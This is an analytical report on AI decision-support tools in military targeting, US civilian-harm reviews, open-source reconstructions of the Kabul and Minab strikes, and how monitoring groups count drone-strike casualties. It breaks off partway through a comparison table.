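# Independent analysis of drone strikes and hidden negligence in reviews of AI-supported military operations

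## How AI-supported strikes are planned and reviewed

An AI-supported strike is an attack in which software helped to find, select or check the target. The United States has had such software in its war zones since December 2017, and Israel has used comparable tools in Gaza and Lebanon. When civilians die in such a strike, the armed force that carried it out usually reviews the case in private, one incident at a time. Journalists, human rights groups and casualty recorders, who document deaths incident by incident from public evidence, run their own inquiries and sometimes reach different conclusions. Larry Lewis, an American analyst of civilian casualties, thinks that reviewing incidents one at a time makes each mistake look excusable, when the mistakes together point to an institution that is not taking enough care. He calls this hidden negligence. Testing the idea requires knowing who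 checks what before a strike and who reviews it afterwards.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once someone switches it on, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Phalanx, the gun that American warships carry against incoming missiles, has worked in roughly this way for decades. A decision-support system only finds, ranks or describes possible targets, and a person formally decides whether to strike. Scholars have written mostly about autonomous weapons. King (2024), in *Digital Targeting*, argues that this emphasis is wrong because armed forces have used AI mainly to process data for intelligence and targeting. The evidence is narrow for such a general claim, since it consists of official strategy papers and two cases, one of them the British Army's mass COVID testing in Liverpool, but the American programme described below fits the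 claim well.

The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* divides the work of decision-support software into describing data, predicting from patterns in it, and recommending a course of action. Among Israel's tools, Gospel lists buildings, Lavender lists people it rates as likely members of armed groups, and Where's Daddy tracks people through their phones. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns against treating military AI as a single weapon because different uses raise different legal problems.

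The Arab Reform Initiative cites reports that Israeli staff spent about 20 seconds approving each machine-generated target. The system still formally counts as decision support because an officer can refuse a target, but the officer cannot check much in that time.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. The first software detected and tracked objects in that video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Katrina Manson's history of the programme, dates the software's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took its place.

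The name "Maven" now covers both a family of computer-vision models and Palantir's Maven Smart System. The models learn from labelled pictures to recognise vehicles, buildings and people. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, took over that work around 2022. The Maven Smart System is a platform that puts the models' detections on one map with many other feeds. It also includes large language models. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic's Claude has filled that role, letting staff question documents and data in ordinary English.

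Palantir's first big contract for the platform, in May 2024, was worth $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the platform become a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations, was already using it. A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) said the new status could in theory let the military begin to run targeting from the platform, which until then had produced targets for people to review.

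### From detection to strike

American doctrine separates planned strikes from hasty ones. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about and have scheduled or put on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24-hour period, and the whole decision may take minutes. A planned strike goes through a six-phase cycle. The commander sets the aims, staff develop and rank targets, and other staff match weapons to them. The commander then approves the list and assigns forces, units carry out the mission, and staff assess the result. Dynamic targeting uses a compressed version of this cycle (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which many people call the kill chain.

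Suppose trucks begin stopping at night at a walled warehouse on the edge of a town. Computer-vision models label the trucks in drone and satellite feeds, and the Maven Smart System shows each detection in a yellow box on a map. The map also shows radar, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024, the version at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. An analyst confirms or rejects the labels and decides whether the warehouse deserves more attention. The software already shapes the outcome at this stage, because an analyst who relies on the boxes may never look outside them.

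Before an attack, staff must make what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a positive identification, based on the target's observed characteristics. A vision model can label a truck, but analysts have to use intercepts, informants and the pattern of visits to infer whether its crates hold rockets or flour. Language models now help them by summarising files and searching thousands of detections for patterns over time. Misidentification, which means attacking a civilian person or place in the mistaken belief that it is a military target, begins at this stage of inference. Confirmation bias, which long predates AI, may lead an analyst who already thinks a warehouse is an arms depot to take the next truck that arrives as further proof.

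Software adds the risk of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without the checking it needs. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, illustrates how this could happen with an invented case. A system uses a man's phone records, social media and camera sightings to score how likely he is to belong to the enemy force. He scores seven out of ten, which is the threshold. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the result. The case shows how a person can formally make the decision and still add almost nothing to it, but because it is fictional, it doesn't show how often this happens.

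The staff also check the warehouse against the no-strike list, the military's list of schools, hospitals, aid offices and other protected places. Each regional command keeps its own list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced by a 2024 edition, assigns the data on schools and religious sites to one division of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the data on hospitals to the agency's medical centre. Software can compare a set of coordinates with the mapped outlines of these sites in moments, but people must enter the outlines first, and the check gives no warning about a school that is missing from the data. A commander may approve an attack on a listed site if the enemy is using it for military purposes, such as storing weapons. The staff must map a school or clinic inside a military base as a separate facility and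 assume that it still serves civilians until they confirm otherwise.

If the list does not rule out striking the warehouse, an analyst estimates the harm to people nearby. The method has five levels, starting with a check of what is near the target and ending with a casualty estimate based on population density tables. The analyst uses software and reference tables to find how far each weapon's effects reach, and considers a smaller bomb or another method of attack to reduce the damage. The images used for the estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set no matching schedule for updating the intelligence database, so a targeting team can have a two-month-old photograph of a building and a years-old record of what the building is used for.

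The commander decides whether to approve a strike, with advice from a military lawyer. The commander weighs the expected harm against the military gain, and sends the case to the Secretary of Defense or the President if the collateral damage may exceed the limits for that theatre. Commanders once also had to ask higher authority if the expected civilian deaths exceeded a fixed number, but the Pentagon removed that number from doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. In a planned strike, the commander approves, amends or rejects a ranked list of targets. If a target is about to leave, such as a group of trucks, an officer may have to decide on that one target from whatever is on the screen. The Maven platform proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and a user can order the attack from the same display.

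The unit confirms that the target is still valid, then strikes it. Drones keep filming and the platform relays the footage to staff, who judge whether the attack had the intended military effect and whether to repeat it. If they see signs of civilian casualties during this assessment, they must report them to a separate team.

Armed forces took all these steps before AI, and software has mainly shortened them. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes AI's contribution the same way in *What is the kill chain*. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. In the 2026 air war against Iran, US forces used Maven in striking 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for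 AI*. CSIS says this speed need not reduce analytical rigour, but its figures measure pace and headcount, not how often the targeting staff were right. Stanley hopes that people and machines will catch each other's mistakes, which presumably requires that people have enough time to check.

### The 2022 action plan

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* on 25 August 2022, according to the Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023). The plan had eleven objectives, and several of the bodies it created would have been involved in the warehouse case. It provided for Civilian Environment Teams to tell commanders about the people living and working around a target, and red teams to argue against a proposed identification before anyone acts on it. Civilian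 Harm Assessment Cells would handle reports of casualties afterwards. Specialist officers would sit in the combatant commands, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would run analysis and training for the whole department.

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction that took effect in December 2023, turned much of the plan into standing rules and set out how commands should review a strike. By October 2024 the department had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 posts, according to the advocacy group CIVIC (2024), though it later cut these teams.

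### Levels of official review

Suppose a relative writes to the command that three workers died in the warehouse. The assessment cell, or a unit the commander picks, begins an initial review by comparing the date, time and place in the message with the log of US operations. If nothing matches, the reviewers can recommend closing the case at that stage.

If something does match, a civilian harm assessment follows. The assessors decide whether a US operation more likely than not killed or injured civilians, how many, and how it happened. That standard is low on paper, and they can meet it without examining imagery. They must not have taken part in the strike, but they may come from a subordinate unit, and the commander or a delegate approves the result. The assessors can recommend changes in practice or a fuller investigation. They do not decide whether anyone broke the law, and the Department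 of Defense does not treat a finding of civilian harm as proof in itself of a violation or of misconduct.

A commander can order an administrative investigation, which the military calls a command investigation, to answer questions the assessment left open or to look into misconduct that criminal investigators don't handle. The commander appoints an officer to conduct it, in the Army under Regulation 15-6. The officer can make findings about individuals, and the commander decides how to act on those findings. If credible information shows that the harm resulted from a crime, the assessors must immediately suspend their work, preserve the evidence and notify the military's criminal investigators, whose inquiry can lead to a court martial.

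Under the rules, one assessment may cover a long series of operations, and the cells must analyse trends. But this work is meant for learning, and when commands pass on lessons from investigations, they must leave out findings about the accountability of individuals. The minimum data recorded for each case include the date, the place, the units involved and details such as whether the strike was deliberate or dynamic, but not the software that helped to choose the target. The instruction also gives the relative who wrote in no right that a court could enforce.

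### Investigators outside the military

People outside the military investigate the same deaths. Reporters visit sites and interview survivors. Casualty recorders such as Airwars build a file on each incident, while groups like Human Rights Watch also judge whether conduct complied with the law of war. The UN Human Rights Council appoints commissions of inquiry, and some UN missions, such as the one in Afghanistan, have kept their own counts of civilian casualties. This work can enter the official process because the assessment cells must consider information from the press, local sources and non-governmental organisations.

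During the 2019 US raid on the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, helicopters fired on a vehicle about 300 metres away. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said that they had been driving home from work at an olive press, but the military rejected his claim. The Pentagon opened a second review in response to an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Shabibi recounts that Manson's book first disclosed in 2026 that Maven's software had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it.

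## Reconstructing a single strike from outside evidence

Anyone who checks a case like Barakat's from outside the military starts without the drone footage, the target file or the record of who approved the attack. They have to rely on public evidence such as phone videos, commercial satellite images, scraps of metal, survivors' accounts and government statements, which researchers call open-source investigation. Two American strikes show how much it can establish. In Kabul, reporters visited the courtyard where a drone had killed ten people on 29 August 2021. In Minab, in southern Iran, missiles killed more than 150 people at a school on 28 February 2026, and most of those who investigated the attack never reached the site.

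### How investigators test each kind of evidence

Posts disappear and copies lose their origin, so investigators begin by saving footage and looking for its earliest version. Airwars, for example, saved a post by Trevor Ball (2026), a former US Army bomb-disposal technician who works with the research collective Bellingcat, and recorded the post's address, its date and the date of capture. To find out whether a clip is old, investigators search the web for still frames from it. In New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), a journalist describes running screenshots of a video from Minab through Google, Bing and Yandex and finding no copy from before 28 February. (The IRGC is Iran's Revolutionary Guard.) This search can expose recycled footage, but not a false caption on a new clip. Ball's post was about a genuine video that was shared in connection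 with Minab but showed a different school hundreds of miles away.

Geolocation finds where an image was filmed by matching landmarks in it to satellite images. The investigator picks out fixed features in the frame, finds the same arrangement from above, and draws sightlines through pairs of objects until the lines meet at the camera. The New Lines journalist spent about 30 minutes looking along one boulevard for a building with the right outline and the right trees. Two other researchers arrived at the same coordinates, but their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems because the journalist had already seen a match posted on Telegram. Geolocation also discredited a picture that supporters of Iran's former monarchy shared as proof that a failed Iranian rocket had hit the school. The picture showed snow-capped mountains, and a researcher traced it to Zanjan, roughly 800 miles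 away. A correct location can still mislead when the camera is far away, because two buildings a hundred metres apart may lie almost on the same sightline.

Once investigators know the place and date, they can estimate the time of day from shadows. They compare a shadow's direction with a simulation of the sun's position, using a tool such as the website SunCalc. This usually narrows the time to a window of about an hour. Shadows alone can't date a video, because the sun takes almost the same path on neighbouring days, and its late February path repeats in mid-October.

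Satellite images from before and after a strike narrow down when the damage happened. Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) found the school intact in an image from 10:23 on the morning of the attack and half destroyed in one from 4 March. The shape of the damage can also suggest the type of weapon, as a hole in the middle of a roof suggests a guided one. But the later image shows all the damage since the earlier one, and analysts disagree about what to count. The news agency AP counted at least five buildings hit in Minab in a reconstruction from the summer of 2026. Amnesty International counted 13, partly by using near-infrared images, in which burnt ground appears black.

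Investigators can identify a missile's model from its fragments. The motors that move a missile's steering fins often survive the blast and carry part numbers, according to Open Source Munitions Portal (2026), a database of weapon remnants that Airwars helps to run. Bellingcat's guide to the database, *Open Source Munitions Portal*, explains that staff search for the version of each photograph closest to the original before experts classify it. A part number can't show where someone picked the part up, and whoever controls the site can move fragments before outsiders see them.

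Witnesses know things that no camera recorded, such as who was in the building and when the teachers began calling parents. They also misjudge times, and they may have something to hide or to fear. For Minab, Amnesty International relied on a resident who had spoken to four people with direct knowledge, and on a teachers' union representative abroad who relayed two more accounts. Survivors also spoke on Iranian state media, but investigators can't treat those interviews as freely given, because Amnesty found that the authorities had forced bereaved families into a state funeral and filmed injured children for propaganda.

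Official statements are most useful for attribution, establishing which armed force carried out a strike. They are stronger evidence when the speaker isn't arguing about that strike. On 4 March, for example, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, showed reporters a map to illustrate the progress of the war, and one of the marked areas happened to include Minab. A denial from a government under suspicion, or an accusation from its enemy, needs other evidence to support it.

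### The Kabul drone strike

Three days before the Kabul strike, an Islamic State bomber killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces expected another attack. A drone followed a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours and fired a Hellfire missile at it. Military officials said the driver had possibly visited an Islamic State safe house and loaded what could be explosives. They took a second, larger explosion as proof that the car held a bomb, and acknowledged at most three civilian deaths.

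The New York Times' *In U.S. drone strike, evidence suggests no ISIS bomb*, from September 2021, identified the driver as Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old electrical engineer who had worked since 2006 for Nutrition and Education International, a Californian aid group. Reporters obtained security-camera footage from the group's Kabul office and interviewed more than a dozen of Ahmadi's colleagues and relatives. The camera's clock was wrong, so reporters visited the office to check the time and matched one scene to a satellite image with a known time, as The New York Times explained in the accompanying film. They could then compare Ahmadi's movements that day with the officials' account.

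| Time | What the reporters found | What US officials described |
|---|---|---|
| About 9:00 | Ahmadi leaves home and collects two colleagues and his boss's laptop (interviews) | A white sedan leaves an alleged safe house north-west of the airport |
| 9:35 | He reaches the office with the two colleagues (camera) | The safe house has told the car to make several stops |
| Late morning to 2:00 | He drives colleagues to a police station to ask permission to hand out food (interviews) | The car keeps making suspicious moves |
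| 2:35 | He fills plastic containers from a hose (camera) | Officials know of no water containers |
| 3:38 | A colleague moves the car further into the driveway (camera) | The car enters an unknown compound south-west of the airport, where four men load wrapped packages |
| About 4:50 | He backs into his courtyard and children run out to the car (relatives) | The crew sees one adult man and no children, and fires |

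The office was where officials had placed the unknown compound, and the times matched, so both accounts almost certainly describe the same car. The footage stops before the most important moment, when the men got into the car, because an employee switched off the office generator at the end of the working day. Reporters had only the three passengers' accounts of how the packages were loaded. Interviewed separately, all three denied loading explosives. They said they had carried two laptops and that the boot held only the water.

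The courtyard held physical evidence that didn't depend on anyone's word. A reporter and the paper's visual investigators examined it the morning after the strike and again four days later. They found Hellfire remnants and containers like those in the office footage. Three weapons experts studied the pictures and saw the small crater and fire damage that one missile would leave. A large second explosion should have knocked down walls, stripped the plants and overturned another car parked there, but none of this had happened. A senior military official then made the weaker claim that explosives in the car were "possible to probable".

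Ahmadi's relatives named ten people who had died, seven of them children aged 2 to 16. Neighbours and an Afghan health official confirmed that people had carried children's bodies from the house.

The article gave an ordinary explanation for everything the drone had filmed, but the reporters never saw the intercepted messages that supposedly linked the car to the safe house, so they couldn't explain that part of the military's case. The morning after the strike, Islamic State fired rockets at the airport from a white Corolla close to a house where Ahmadi had stopped, which may explain part of the suspicion. A senior official told NPR (2021) on 11 September that Central Command still considered the target legitimate. By the end of the month the Pentagon had accepted responsibility for killing ten civilians, and an Air Force review later blamed error rather than criminal negligence.

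Few strikes leave this much evidence. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The August 29 Drone Strike In Kabul* quotes Luke Hartig, who thinks the reconstruction was possible only because the newspaper had reported from Kabul for years. He points out that nobody had covered the countless strikes in places like Lower Shabelle in Somalia in the same way. The strikes that outsiders have reconstructed well are therefore a poor sample of all strikes.

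### The Minab school strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, and missiles hit both on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Iran's government shut down the internet that day. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) noted that foreign media needed explicit approval to report from the country. The first investigators therefore worked from satellite images and the videos that still got out.

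Nobody seriously disputes what the missiles hit. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* used new Planet satellite images to show that the attack had struck a clinic and other buildings in the compound as well as the school, and three outside specialists agreed. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* compared satellite data from 28 February and 2 March and found that, within 5 kilometres, the strikes had damaged only the school and at least six buildings in the compound. This suggests that the attacker chose these buildings rather than bombing the town at large.

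It is less clear whether the compound was still a working base. In PBS's *At Iranian school devastated by airstrike*, a resident told a visiting reporter that the area had stopped being a military facility more than a decade earlier. But Amnesty International saw probable new guard positions in an image from December 2025, and *Analysis suggests school was hit amid U.S. strikes on Iranian naval base* (Browne and Boxerman, 2026) reports that a motorist's video from the day of the strike shows the Guard's insignia on two entrances.

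Browne and Boxerman, writing for the New York Times in the first week, had no weapon fragments and argued mostly from geography that the United States was responsible. Caine had said that US forces were attacking along Iran's southern coast while Israel operated mainly farther north. Browne and Boxerman also rejected the theory of a stray Iranian rocket, because one rocket could not have hit several buildings so precisely.

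On 8 March Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency published a video of a missile hitting the clinic. Bellingcat was the first to locate it, by comparing trees, walls, power poles and cables with satellite images, its head of research told Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026) in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*. Other newsrooms did the same with other landmarks. Frankel, of AP, matched a flat-roofed building and some vehicles. In *U.S. tomahawk hit naval base beside Iranian school, video shows*, Browne and Ismay (2026) matched a worn path and piles of debris to satellite images from the days after the strike. In OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026), NPR's journalists matched the clinic's sign and added that AI-generated videos don't usually contain details of an obscure place. That argument gets weaker as video generators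 improve, so the landmarks are stronger evidence.

The missile looked like a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that neither Israel nor Iran has. Four of the five munitions experts Reuters consulted thought it was a Tomahawk, and the fifth thought it was a glide bomb. President Trump, who had blamed Iran for the strike, responded by falsely claiming that Iran also had Tomahawks.

Iranian state media then published photographs of missile parts on a table near the ruins. The Irish Times' *Fragments of US-made missile seen in photos taken by Iran* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, describes an antenna marked with the number of a 2014 US defence contract and a motor part from an Ohio company, Globe Motors. The motor part and a circuit board matched remnants from Tomahawk attacks in Yemen. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, examined such photographs for Reuters and found no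 sign of manipulation. But nobody outside Iran could establish where the parts had been found, and a fragment from the naval compound would look the same as one from the school.

Later in March, Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* presented evidence that makes the missile harder to tie to the school. It examined two further videos, both released by Iran's foreign ministry. The first was filmed from more than 2.5 kilometres away, and its shadows indicate a time between 10:30 and 11:30 in the morning. It shows at least ten impacts in 50 seconds. The fourth was in the area of the school, though Bellingcat couldn't distinguish the school from another building about 100 metres away. The second video shows three Tomahawks hitting the clinic and two other buildings. One of these impacts also appears in the Mehr video, where shadows indicate a time between 13:30 and 14:30. Footage of the smouldering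 school dates from around the time of the first video. The school was therefore hit in a morning wave of missiles, and the Tomahawks that experts identified on film came in a second wave that afternoon.

Early reports treated the filmed Tomahawk as part of the attack that destroyed the school. After Bellingcat's work, the claim that a Tomahawk hit the school is an inference from the fragments and from Caine's statement that Navy Tomahawks were the first weapons fired from the sea. The inference is probably right, and a preliminary military inquiry reached the same conclusion, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026). American responsibility doesn't depend on the type of missile. An Israeli military spokesman knew of no Israeli operation in the area, and in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the incident "correlated" with a US strike.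 This evidence makes US responsibility close to certain, though Washington has not formally accepted it.

Investigators know less about the minutes in which the school collapsed. The provincial governor gave the time as 10:45, but a teacher who survived put the first missile at around 11:16 and a second less than a minute later. The later time fits better with the earliest social media reports, which came just after 11:30. A father told Middle East Eye that the school had called him after one strike and that another killed his daughter before he could reach her. His account implies a longer gap between strikes than the teacher's, although both describe the morning, before the afternoon wave. AP couldn't determine how many weapons hit the school.

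### The dead at Minab

The Red Crescent counted at least 108 dead on the first day and a total of 153 on the second. Iranian authorities later settled on 168, while foreign reports often gave 175. In April the local prosecutor lowered the figure to 156, including a six-month foetus. These changes do not necessarily indicate dishonesty. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said doctors could not at first identify about 40 percent of the bodies, and many families had to wait for DNA tests.

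Some official details looked suspicious. Officials described a girls' school, and IranWire asked why there were boys among the victims. Two schools appear to have shared the building. Reuters found a boys' school at the same address, and Iran's ISNA agency described boys on the ground floor and girls above.

Airwars (2026) tried to name every victim. Its researchers went through dozens of sources and rebuilt family trees to link siblings and parents. They counted a name from the prosecutor's list toward their minimum only if they also found it in an independent source. By October 2026 they had 157 named dead and an upper figure of 168, with 123 to 125 children among them. Much of the supporting material comes from Iranian news agencies, so it isn't wholly independent of the state, but the list also draws on posts and interviews by individual parents. The minimum is reliable enough to show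 that this was a mass killing of children, with about a dozen deaths still uncertain.

### What the attacker could have known and did know

The school was easy to recognise from above. An image from October 2013 shows the building inside the military compound, with guard posts along the walls. Amnesty International found that by October 2016, new walls separated the school from the base, two guard posts were gone and the site had three gates of its own. Reuters saw murals on the school's outer walls in images from 2018, and playground markings in images from the months before the strike. The school's website had dozens of photographs of pupils and gave its address as "behind Asef Brigade", the name of the missile unit next door. A local business listing showed a sign in the alley marked "Girls School".

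Hindsight makes some of this evidence seem more obvious than it was. Reuters searched for a school whose name and location it already knew. A targeting analyst has coordinates and a label, and would have to doubt the label before thinking to look for a website. Missing what the satellite images showed is harder to excuse, given the American rules on recent images and on schools inside bases. It is fair to conclude that a careful check would have found the school.

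The images can't show whether anyone made that check. Al Jazeera's *Iran girls’ school targeting likely ‘deliberate’* (2026) and NPR drew opposite conclusions from much the same images in the same week. Al Jazeera's investigators thought the school was probably a deliberate target because it had been visibly separate from the base for ten years. Jeffrey Lewis, the satellite-imagery specialist whom NPR consulted, thought it more likely that planners had failed to update an old target list. The precision of the hit shows that somebody aimed at that building, but it is equally consistent with the attacker knowing it was a school and with the attacker believing it was part of the base. Lewis's reading is more plausible because the building once belonged to the base and the attack also hit the rest of the compound, but these facts don't prove it.

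Outsiders have had to rely on insiders to learn what the attackers believed, and the insiders' accounts don't fully agree. One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building had been an approved target, identified as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether US forces had missed the depot or mistaken the school for it. In July, members of Congress were still demanding the Pentagon's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

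In the Kabul case, too, knowledge of the decision came from the military's own files. *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* reports that the New York Times had to sue Central Command to obtain the drone footage. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) recounts that another lawsuit produced 66 redacted pages of the command's inquiry in January 2023. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed open-source work on Minab, saying it could not determine what had happened. He was wrong about the building and the missiles. He had a point about the reasons for the strike, but his own department was withholding the evidence about them.

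Outside evidence is least useful for determining whether AI played a role in a strike. A missile makes the same crater whether a person, an old database or a language model first proposed the coordinates, and neither fragments nor survivors can show what an analyst saw on screen. Officials told The New York Times that the Minab inquiry had examined whether AI was to blame and that human error was the more likely cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same view from unnamed sources. They may be right, but no one can check this from public evidence. Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* therefore calls for official investigations to cover any use of AI in the intelligence, the targeting decisions and the precautions.

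## Counting strikes and civilian deaths

Reporters and analysts spent months investigating the strikes on Kabul and Minab, but most strikes get only a few lines in a local news report, if anyone reports them. To assess a whole campaign, monitoring groups collect these reports in a database, with one entry per attack, and add up the deaths.

Four groups have produced many of the public figures for American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, studied these strikes from 2010 to 2020 and handed its monitoring to Airwars in 2019. The other two are New America, a think tank, and the Long War Journal, a project of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, both based in Washington. For the same country and year, one group's minimum count of civilian deaths has been more than twenty times another's. Much of the gap comes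 from differences in the rules the groups use to turn news reports into data.

### From news reports to database entries

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Our methodology* counts missiles that hit one place in a short time as one strike, and missiles that land more than an hour or more than a couple of miles apart as separate strikes. Armed forces define a strike more loosely. According to Airwars' *Methodology*, the US-led coalition against Islamic State used "a strike" for both one bomb on a lone vehicle and dozens of bombs on a compound.

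Africa Command, which runs US military operations in Somalia, counted its attack of 1 February 2025 as a single strike, according to New America's *How Many Strikes Has AFRICOM Declared in Somalia in 2025?* (2025). Task & Purpose reported that more than a dozen aircraft took part and dropped 124,000 pounds of munitions. A strike total is therefore a poor measure of the amount of bombing. Long War Journal (2026) counted 132 US strikes in Somalia in 2025, while New America counted 124, according to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*.

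Airwars counts incidents, each defined as a time and place at which sources allege that an attack caused harm. In August 2021 Africa Command confirmed airstrikes near the Somali town of Qaycad, and Somali authorities described two separate strikes, so Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* has two entries. About 15 strikes probably hit the southern town of Jamaame in November 2025, but Airwars recorded them as one incident because nobody could tell which strike caused which deaths.

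The groups also use different sources. For Pakistan, New America used a set list of wire services, newspapers and broadcasters and did no fieldwork. Singh (2013) notes in *A Meta-Study of Drone Strike Casualties* that anyone can repeat this method, but that its results are only as good as the reporting. The Long War Journal combines press and US military reports with its own reporting. The Bureau added court filings, leaked documents and three field investigations in Pakistan. It excluded some sources, including Iran's Press TV, whose reports of US drone strikes in Somalia it judged not credible. Airwars accepts almost any source that describes a specific event, including Facebook posts and propaganda from armed groups, and uses its grading to show how good the evidence is.

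Researchers then have to work out which reports describe the same attack and the same people. Airwars drew on 35 sources for Jamaame, which gave tolls of 10, 12 and 25, different dates, and different spellings of names. Airwars treated seven-month-old Nurto in one account and ten-month-old Layla in another as the same baby girl. It also noted that two bereaved men with similar names might be the same man. The victim list marks 21 people as killed, which is also the published minimum, and three of them are the wife and children of one of these men. If those three also appear on the list under other names, the minimum is too high.

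Treating separate strikes as one can make the death count too low. Grut and Shah (2012), in *Counting Drone Strike Deaths*, rechecked every reported strike in Pakistan in 2011 for Columbia Law School's Human Rights Clinic. They found that on 11 July one strike killed at least five people and another killed at least ten. New America gave a minimum of seven for the two together because it relied on a BBC report that covered only one of them.

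Establishing who was a civilian is often harder than establishing how many people died. News reports from Pakistan in 2011 described 330 to 575 of the dead as militants, and for 100 to 219 of them, the only source was an anonymous official. The word "militant" has no agreed legal meaning. Some civilians also lose their legal protection while they take part in fighting, so two careful researchers can classify the same person differently.

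Each group has a default for classifying the dead when reports are unclear. New America called them militants if at least two reports did so and the others used a neutral word such as "people". It called them civilians if at least two outlets explicitly mentioned civilians, women or children, and "unknown" if only one did. The Long War Journal put everyone in one of two categories, and Singh found no explanation of how it chose between them. The Bureau counted civilians and total deaths but not militants. Airwars (2023) explained in its notes on Gaza that it assumes a victim was a civilian unless a source indicates otherwise.

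Sources disagree about how many people died and who they were, so most of these groups publish ranges. For one strike on 7 January 2011, the Columbia clinic recorded four to six deaths, of which zero to six were civilians and zero to six were militants. The Bureau and Airwars also use zero as the minimum when accounts conflict over who the victims were. If a source later corrects its own toll, they use the new number. The Long War Journal gives single figures. When one news agency reported 11 dead and another 12, the journal's editor, Bill Roggio, used 12, the figure in the later report, which came from the agency he trusted more. He may well have been right, but a reader who sees only "12" can't tell that the agencies disagreed.

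### Airwars's grades

Airwars gives each strike a status that shows how well the sources establish who attacked. The status is "declared" if an armed force has acknowledged the strike, "likely" if the sources point to one force, "contested" if they disagree about who attacked, and "single source claim" if only one source names the attacker. A separate harm grade describes the evidence that the attacker killed or injured civilians. The death tolls below come from Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* and cover 2007 to late 2025.

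| Grade | What the evidence must show | Civilian deaths in Somalia | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | An armed force has accepted responsibility for the harm | 91–167, together with "fair" | 37, together with "fair" |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources report the harm, and the force probably or certainly acted nearby | Included above | Included above |
| Weak | Only one source makes the claim, sometimes with names or pictures | 89–98 | 25 |
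| Contested | Sources blame different forces, or ground fighting as well | 53–122 | 23 |
| Discounted | The dead were combatants, another force was probably responsible, or the attack probably harmed no civilians | 11–20 | 14 |

Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* records the status of a strike separately from its grade for civilian harm, so a strike can be certain while the harm remains doubtful. Africa Command declared a strike at Ugunji in March 2024 and said it had killed three members of al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that controls much of rural Somalia. A source linked to al-Shabaab said that five farmers had died. *Civilian Casualties* lists the strike as declared and grades the harm "weak". For an attack that killed two women and two children in Qandala district in January 2025, it grades the harm "fair" but lists the strike as a single source claim.

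Airwars also adapts its rules to each war. In Gaza it can grade an incident "fair" when only one source names the attacker, because local reporters usually take Israeli responsibility for granted. This is sensible, but it means that deaths graded "fair" in Gaza and Somalia meet slightly different standards.

Airwars also publishes a total of 244 to 407 alleged deaths in Somalia, which sums all the rows in the table, including deaths that Airwars discounted. Without those, the range is 233 to 387. The range of 91 to 167 is a more defensible starting point. The United States has accepted five deaths, and the gap depends partly on how its own reviews work.

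The grades describe the quality of the reporting and aren't probabilities. A well-documented death in a town can quickly reach "fair", while an equally real one in a village with a single local source may stay "weak" permanently.

### How the monitors' totals differ

Three of the groups can be compared most closely for Pakistan in 2011, because Grut and Shah went through those groups' entries strike by strike. Singh compared the figures again in July 2013.

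| Count for Pakistan, 2011 | Total killed, as of 2012 | Civilians killed, as of 2012 | Civilians killed, as of July 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
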